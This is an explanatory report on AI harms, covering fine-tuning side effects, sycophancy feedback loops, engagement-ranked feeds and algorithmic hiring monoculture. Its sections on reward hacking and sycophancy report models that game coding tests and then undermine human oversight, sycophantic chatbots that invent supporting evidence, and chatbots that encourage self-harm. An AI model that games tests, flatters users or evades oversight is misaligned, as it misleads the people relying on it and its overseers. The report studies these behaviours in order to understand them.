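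The explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. An existing persona could make the broad solution easy to reach, and stopping early would then limit how far the model moves towards it. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, since each account rests on different models, data and training methods. If overtraining is the main cause, a developer can often just stop training sooner, but if harmful data pushes the model towards an existing persona from the first step, the developer also has to check the data or monitor the model's internal activity.

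### A friendlier model that makes more mistakes

Harmless training goals have side effects too, so screening out insecure code and bad medical advice may not prevent them all. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

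All five models became less accurate. The paper's summary gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in its statistical analysis are lower. The error rate rose by 7.4 points on plain questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so even the smallest of these increases is substantial.

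On standard tests, the warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and a set of maths problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. A likely reason for the errors is that models learn from what people write, and people who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others. Training that strengthens the warm tone may also strengthen the habit of agreeing.

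A wrong medical answer harms the person who relies on it. The extra errors for people who write while sad also harm them as a group, and a developer who tested only plain questions would miss this harm. It is uncertain how often this happens in commercial products, since companies may use more elaborate training than the study did. However, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic.

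### When a model learns to exploit its training tasks

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For coding tasks, the score often comes from automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass these without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

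In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in which models that had learned to exploit flawed coding tasks also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by undermining human oversight. Nobody had rewarded them for this wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model with 70 billion parameters. Misalignment rose as the model learned to exploit the tasks, but not in training runs where it never learned to do so.

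Anthropic's researchers had found that if the training instructions described the exploits as acceptable, the model still exploited the tasks but its other behaviour stayed close to normal. This remedy also worked for Jose and Stastny. In the control with the security course, a stated purpose similarly changed what the model learned from the same behaviour. The remedy may not be dependable, since another group that repeated the experiment on other models found no measurable benefit.

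Jose and Stastny then tried to give a model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such exploits as useful to developers. After this training, the model described the exploits favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to exploit the tasks, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. A developer who relied on its statements about exploits would have expected it to be less misaligned.

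### What developers could have predicted

Some of this was foreseeable. By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so careful developers already had reason to retest refusals after fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues used research on how people talk to one another to predict that training models to be warmer would make them less accurate. Developers also knew that models exploit flawed scoring. They had much less reason to expect that training a model on a few thousand pieces of bad code would lead it to advise murder, or that a model's cheating on coding tests would extend to how it treated its overseers.

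The obvious tests would not have caught these faults either. Betley's model refused to give a napalm recipe, but its faults appeared when researchers asked it what to do when bored. The warm models passed the usual benchmarks, and their faults appeared when researchers added a sad remark to a factual question. Attempts to correct such faults can also make them harder to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in good data, or fine-tuning on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on questions that resembled the harmful training data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that reliable testing before release has become harder.

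Now that these effects are known, a developer who fine-tunes a model without checking for them can no longer call them unforeseeable. Predicting which dataset will cause which fault is still difficult. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception. A forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that saw 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system, in which an AI auditor searches the whole dataset and a statistical model combines its findings with past results, scored 0.80.

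That is good enough to help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but not to replace testing the trained model. The system also needs results from earlier fine-tuning runs and a fault specified in advance for it to predict. Betley's team had neither for emergent misalignment when they started training on insecure code.

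## Feedback between a system and its users

The faults described so far came from training data that developers chose. After release, developers also learn from users, whom the system has already influenced. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes what people believe or do, and their reactions shape its next output.

User feedback usually shapes a system through a proxy for the company's real goal. A chatbot company wants to help people, and a social network may want to show posts that people are glad to have read, but nobody can measure either directly for millions of users. Companies instead count thumbs-up ratings, clicks or minutes of use, and adjust the system to raise the count. This works while the count and the real goal rise together. But people also give good ratings to flattery and click on posts that make them angry, so a system tuned hard enough on ratings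 or clicks will tend to favour both.

Feedback loops between a system and its users run at different speeds. Within a conversation, each reply depends on what the user and the model have already written, so a loop can form in minutes without any further training. Training a model on user ratings creates a slower loop, which takes weeks or months. On a social network, users also learn which posts spread, and their posting habits may take years to change.

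### When a loop fades and when it runs away

Suppose a user leans slightly towards a false belief, and each exchange with a chatbot multiplies that lean by a fixed number *g*, the gain of the loop. After *n* exchanges, the lean is *gⁿ* times its original size. Over 25 exchanges, a gain of 1.2 makes the lean about 95 times as large, while a gain of 0.8 leaves less than half a per cent of it. A tester who looked at only one exchange would see little difference between chatbots with these two gains.

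A loop with a gain below 1 can still do harm. If the chatbot also adds the same small push *p* in every exchange, the pushes accumulate towards *p*/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the gain. That is five times the single push at a gain of 0.8 and 20 times at 0.95.

Confidence cannot keep growing at a fixed rate, since nobody can be more than certain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model with this limit. An imaginary user does not know whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 per cent of the time. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and she revises her belief exactly as probability theory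 requires. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, which would move her from 50 to 60 per cent. An impartial chatbot reports a true fact picked at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence.

With these settings and a chatbot that is always sycophantic, a user's slight lean, measured by the logarithm of the odds, at first grows by an average factor of about 1.2 per exchange. Growth then slows because no reply can multiply the odds by more than 1.5. The user becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has received 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it. This happened in about half of the simulated 100-round conversations, and in almost none with an impartial chatbot. The rate was measurably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

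Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, because a selection of true statements could still mislead. Warning users also helped. They soon noticed an extremely sycophantic chatbot and discounted its replies, but one that was sycophantic in half its replies or fewer still misled some of them.

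The simulation shows that a belief can escalate even when the user reasons perfectly. It can't show how often this happens to real people, because its simulated user has no source except the chatbot, while real people also hear from friends, doctors and newspapers. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which outside evidence that is strong and authentic enough can return a deluded user to an accurate belief. If that holds for real people, the same chatbot is more dangerous to someone who is isolated.

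### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a proxy went wrong. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For an update to its GPT-4o model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

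Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well.

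The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

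The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had also rewarded, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would do well in it. Testing the changes one at a time was not enough either, since the problem seems to have come from their combination. In terms of the risk management cycle, OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a possible risk but had not analysed it, so it had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings when it decided on the release. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

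OpenAI's accounts explain how users' ratings changed the model but don't cover the model's effect on users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot randomly set to be sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward sycophancy despite its worse effect on users.

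The experiment measured people's intentions after a single conversation about a fairly minor dispute, so it doesn't show what they did later. But the behaviour it tested is common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer in the wrong. In 51 per cent of cases, on average, the models told the writer they were not at fault.

### Dependence, delusion and self-harm

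The best causal evidence on longer use concerns attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one model ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warmer versions also increased attachment. Averaged over the month, their users reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

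A warm model's appeal fades as the novelty wears off, while users' wish to continue using it grows. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health. They also concluded that ratings from short interactions, the kind that developers usually train on, overstate how much people will like a warm model after a month. Both the model's appeal and the attachment it produced peaked at moderate warmth.

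Studies of loneliness are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The experiment randomly assigned voice or text and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

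*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that using chatbots for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Measuring the same people twice makes it easier to see which change came first. But the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so something else in users' lives could explain both changes, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

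Most of the evidence on delusions consists of individual cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Expressions of romantic interest from either side predicted that the conversation would last more than twice as long.

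Moore and colleagues also found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. Replies that encourage or facilitate self-harm are dangerous whatever caused the user's distress. But the researchers chose these conversations because something had gone wrong, and they had no comparison group, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users. The longer conversations also don't prove that romantic messages keep people talking, since people who are already deeply involved may write such messages and stay longer.

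Psychiatrists have been cautious about saying that chatbots cause psychosis. In one published case, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, a mechanism they call provisional. This mechanism fits the simulations and the experiments on sycophancy, but those studies tested imaginary users and minor disputes, so extending their results to psychosis remains an inference.

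### A small rate among hundreds of millions of users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the three rates correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week. These figures can't be added because some users belong to more than one group.

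The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. If 100 people in a million were in crisis and a detector wrongly flagged one healthy person in a thousand, it would flag about 1,000 healthy people and at most 100 who need help. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, and its detector also misses some people.

More importantly, these are estimates of how many users are in distress, and many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The number that matters for risk management is

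harmed users = *N* × *r* × *h*

where *N* is the number of users, *r* is the share in crisis and *h* is the share of those whom the chatbot makes worse. Nobody knows *h*. If it were 1 per cent for people with signs of suicidal planning, the chatbot would make 12,000 people worse in a week. For a user picked at random the risk would be about 1 in 67,000, which few people would worry about, but a health authority could hardly ignore 12,000 cases. The chatbot may also help some people in crisis, and Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting a role in suicide prevention. A full account would have to count them too.

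The usual experiments are too small to find *h*. If its participants resembled ChatGPT's users, a trial of 2,028 people, like that of Kirk and colleagues, would be expected to include only one or two with signs of psychosis or mania. Such a trial can measure a modest change in the average person but would almost certainly miss a severe effect on a few. Companies have enough conversations to study rare harms, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records of such cases with independent researchers and health authorities.

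Scale also means that one decision affects all users at once. The April update reached everyone using ChatGPT within two days. If such an update raised *h* from 1 to 2 per cent, there would be another 12,000 cases a week in the example above, although any one doctor might see none of them. Updates can reduce harm just as quickly. OpenAI estimated that its October changes led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards across several areas of mental health. However, this estimate doesn't measure how users fared, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

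### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies built similar loops long before chatbots became popular. A ranked feed orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. If people engage more with posts that attack their political opponents, the ranking software shows them more such posts, which may make them more hostile and more likely to engage with the next one. This would harm public debate as well as the user.

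Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the first part of this loop on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the top ten posts from the user's ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts without being told which feed each came from.

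Compared with posts in the chronological feed, those in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD, a measure of how much ratings vary), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about that side (0.17 SD). Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political posts less (0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what people said they wanted to see, at least in politics.

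When Milli and colleagues replaced the proxy and re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts written by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might avoid this side effect.

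*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether hostile posts change attitudes, using the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. (*Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.) A browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some users and added more for others. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers assigned the changes at random, so this is good evidence of causation. However, they surveyed people the day after the experiment and did not test whether the effect lasted.

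A longer experiment found a similarly small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives designed to reduce hostility or add reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of opposing parties, by about 0.03 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th to the 49th percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals more than two years of growth. They found no effect on well-being or news knowledge.

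Earlier experiments with Meta found no effect on polarisation when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, roughly from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off, which may be one reason the Meta experiments found no effect. Neither switch on X affected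 polarisation or party loyalty.

An experiment that turns ranking off can therefore find no effect even if turning it on had one. For risk managers, this also means that withdrawing a system may not undo its effects. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but that would not by itself reverse beliefs users had already formed.

Together, the field experiments are evidence against the claim that ranking alone quickly turns ordinary users into extremists. They provide less evidence about the slowest feedback loop, in which writers learn what the ranking rewards, because changing what a few thousand people see barely changes the incentives of everyone who posts. Milli and colleagues add that if ranking has already led people to write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds would then understate how much ranking has changed public debate.

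## Errors that fall on groups

A system can harm a group without any feedback loop, just by making more mistakes about some people than about others. Suppose a model checks benefit claims and is right about 98 per cent of the people in nine-tenths of the population, but only 68 per cent of those in the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

Among 10,000 claimants, the model makes 180 mistakes about the larger group of 9,000 and 320 about the smaller group of 1,000. The smaller group is a tenth of the claimants but bears 64 per cent of the mistakes. An official would not see this disparity in the average error rate or in any single file, as with the hiring model described earlier.

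The claimants are no better placed to notice. Someone wrongly refused knows only her own outcome, and may not know it was a mistake. To see the pattern, she would have to learn which other refusals were wrong and what those people had in common. That might be something nobody thinks to ask about, such as having two surnames. Most members of her group get the right decision, so many of the people she asks will have no complaint.

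Measuring each group's error rate requires a record of who belongs to which group, a reliable measure of the right answer, and enough cases. A random sample of 1,000 claimants would include about 100 from the smaller group, enough to estimate its error rate to within about 9 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to reveal this gap. For a group that made up 1 per cent of claimants, the same sample would give a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

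### A badly chosen target

Counting errors by group does not help if the system's target is wrong. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm, affecting millions of people, that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced the error to unequal spending. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm scored them as needing less help. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

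The algorithm could have passed an audit of its cost predictions for both groups, because it could forecast each group's spending correctly and still misjudge that group's health. The patients it failed to put forward received no refusal they could dispute. When the researchers and the manufacturer retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent. The developers could have foreseen this harm by asking whether cost reflected health equally well in every group, since unequal access to care in the United States was well known.

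### Averages that hide a disparity

What an analysis averages over matters as much as which groups it compares. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model then recommended them for the position or did not.

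US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact, which can prompt an investigation. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so the vendor passes.

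Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, as US guidelines do, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions. Nearly 31 per cent of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions. Such cases don't show up in the overall figures because disparities in different jobs can cancel out. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall figures for men and women could be identical.

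Pymetrics had tried to remove group differences from every model it built, and its games included no questions about race, which makes the result more worrying. But a disparity does not by itself show error, and the researchers could not tell who would have done the jobs well. Most applicants had also not stated their race. The finding still bears directly on the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software. The city's official example appears to merge data from all positions and employers, and pymetrics passed when its results were calculated that way.

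### Ten employers and one model

Employers can also together exclude a group of people, even when none of them would do so alone. This can happen under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use one model with the same cut-off, the chance is 50 per cent. It is 25 per cent if the employers are split between two independent models, and about 3 per cent if they are split between five. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in every case, so its own records would look the same.

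The people rejected everywhere may have only a low score in common. Discrimination law protects people by traits such as race, sex and age, so it may not protect them.

The pymetrics data show a milder form of this. Only 42 models served more than one employer, but the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and models that weigh the same results in similar ways tend to agree. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have got none. Among those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none, compared with about 0.02 per cent by the same calculation. These comparisons are rough because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate,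 and the observed share of applicants with no recommendation was above that baseline for every number of applications.

They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants had to try 25 models before the share rejected by every model they tried fell below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

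For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment by Kline and others, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. This is some evidence that a common vendor adds to repeated rejection, but the experiment understates how often ordinary employers would reject the same people. Kline's team wrote its applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters working separately would reject some of the same weak candidates. Without an independent measure of ability, nobody can say how many of the repeated rejections at pymetrics were mistakes.

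### When a more accurate model makes hiring worse

Monoculture can hurt employers too, even if the shared model is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

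The effect comes from the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, it always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. If the two rankings are equally accurate, the average benefit of a separate opinion is

benefit = (chance that the two first choices differ) × (average gap in quality between a ranking's first and second choices when they differ)

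The theorem needs two conditions. One is that this gap is positive, meaning that a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second even when an equally good ranking puts somebody else first. The other is that the second firm does better when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking, because a strong candidate is then more likely to remain available.

If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own recruiter when the algorithm is only as accurate as a recruiter, and better with the algorithm when it is far more accurate. At some level of accuracy in between, the two options are equally good for that firm, yet both firms would do better if both used recruiters, because each would face a weaker competitor. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, although together they hire worse people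 than they would with recruiters.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect ranking, but not in every model. In another, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking. The losses in the worked examples are small. In one with three candidates, the quality of the people hired falls by about 4 per cent, and in one with three firms, each firm's average result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that accuracy at each firm produces good collective results, but it is weak evidence that hiring has actually become worse.

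### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers can avoid monoculture by buying from different vendors only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often make the same ones. On one set of multiple-choice exams, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

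Models can be expected to share more wrong answers than random picking would produce, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Shared errors still cause practical problems. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

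Numerical estimates show how little a second or third model may add. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models, at which 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

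The similarity varies a lot with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Google's Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. An employer can't assume that two models are independent or alike without testing them on the decisions it wants them to make.

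Testing models in pairs can also miss errors that all of them share. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are unrelated. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 per cent. The result is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But the reasoning applies directly to hiring, where the number of people rejected by every employer depends on all the employers' decisions taken together.

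Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score real CVs against real job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a model picked at random. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate.

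### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is now considering whether applicants can bring such a complaint together. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He alleged that its AI recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined the case. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers turned them down almost every time without an interview, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

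In that May 2025 order, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. She reasoned that whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40 is an issue "susceptible to common proof", as quoted in MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025). A court can examine the software's effect on all of these applicants, whereas one applicant's rejections prove little. Workday told the court that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, a legal blog.

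In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software can weed out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that few such lawsuits have been filed, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when an employer uses AI.

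More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports from the filings that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. It says that 112 of the employers concerned had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Applicants, it says, describe the same rejections or silence from both groups. If so, the rejections alone can't show that the software caused them. Workday also says that the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

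Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### The case for a shared model

Raghavan, who helped to prove the 2021 theorem, has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that an employer with a vacancy works down its list until somebody takes the job, rather than stopping at a fixed cut-off. When employers share a ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice of the next. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model. This is a strong objection to the ten-employer example, which counts rejections at the screening stage, not how many people end up out of work.

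Kim's simulations support part of the argument. When the number of jobs was fixed and every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the top candidates could choose among many offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model, but raised it sevenfold when firms ranked people at random. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply widely. When all firms used one randomly chosen model, they did worst at hiring the people human raters thought best. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but the models were also more accurate.

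Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the choice of hiring model can affect who gets them. If all employers use the same model and it ranks one group at the bottom, they will all pass over that group, while several models with different biases would spread the harm. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but reply that a shared model without such a bias could not exclude the group, whereas a mixture of models still might.

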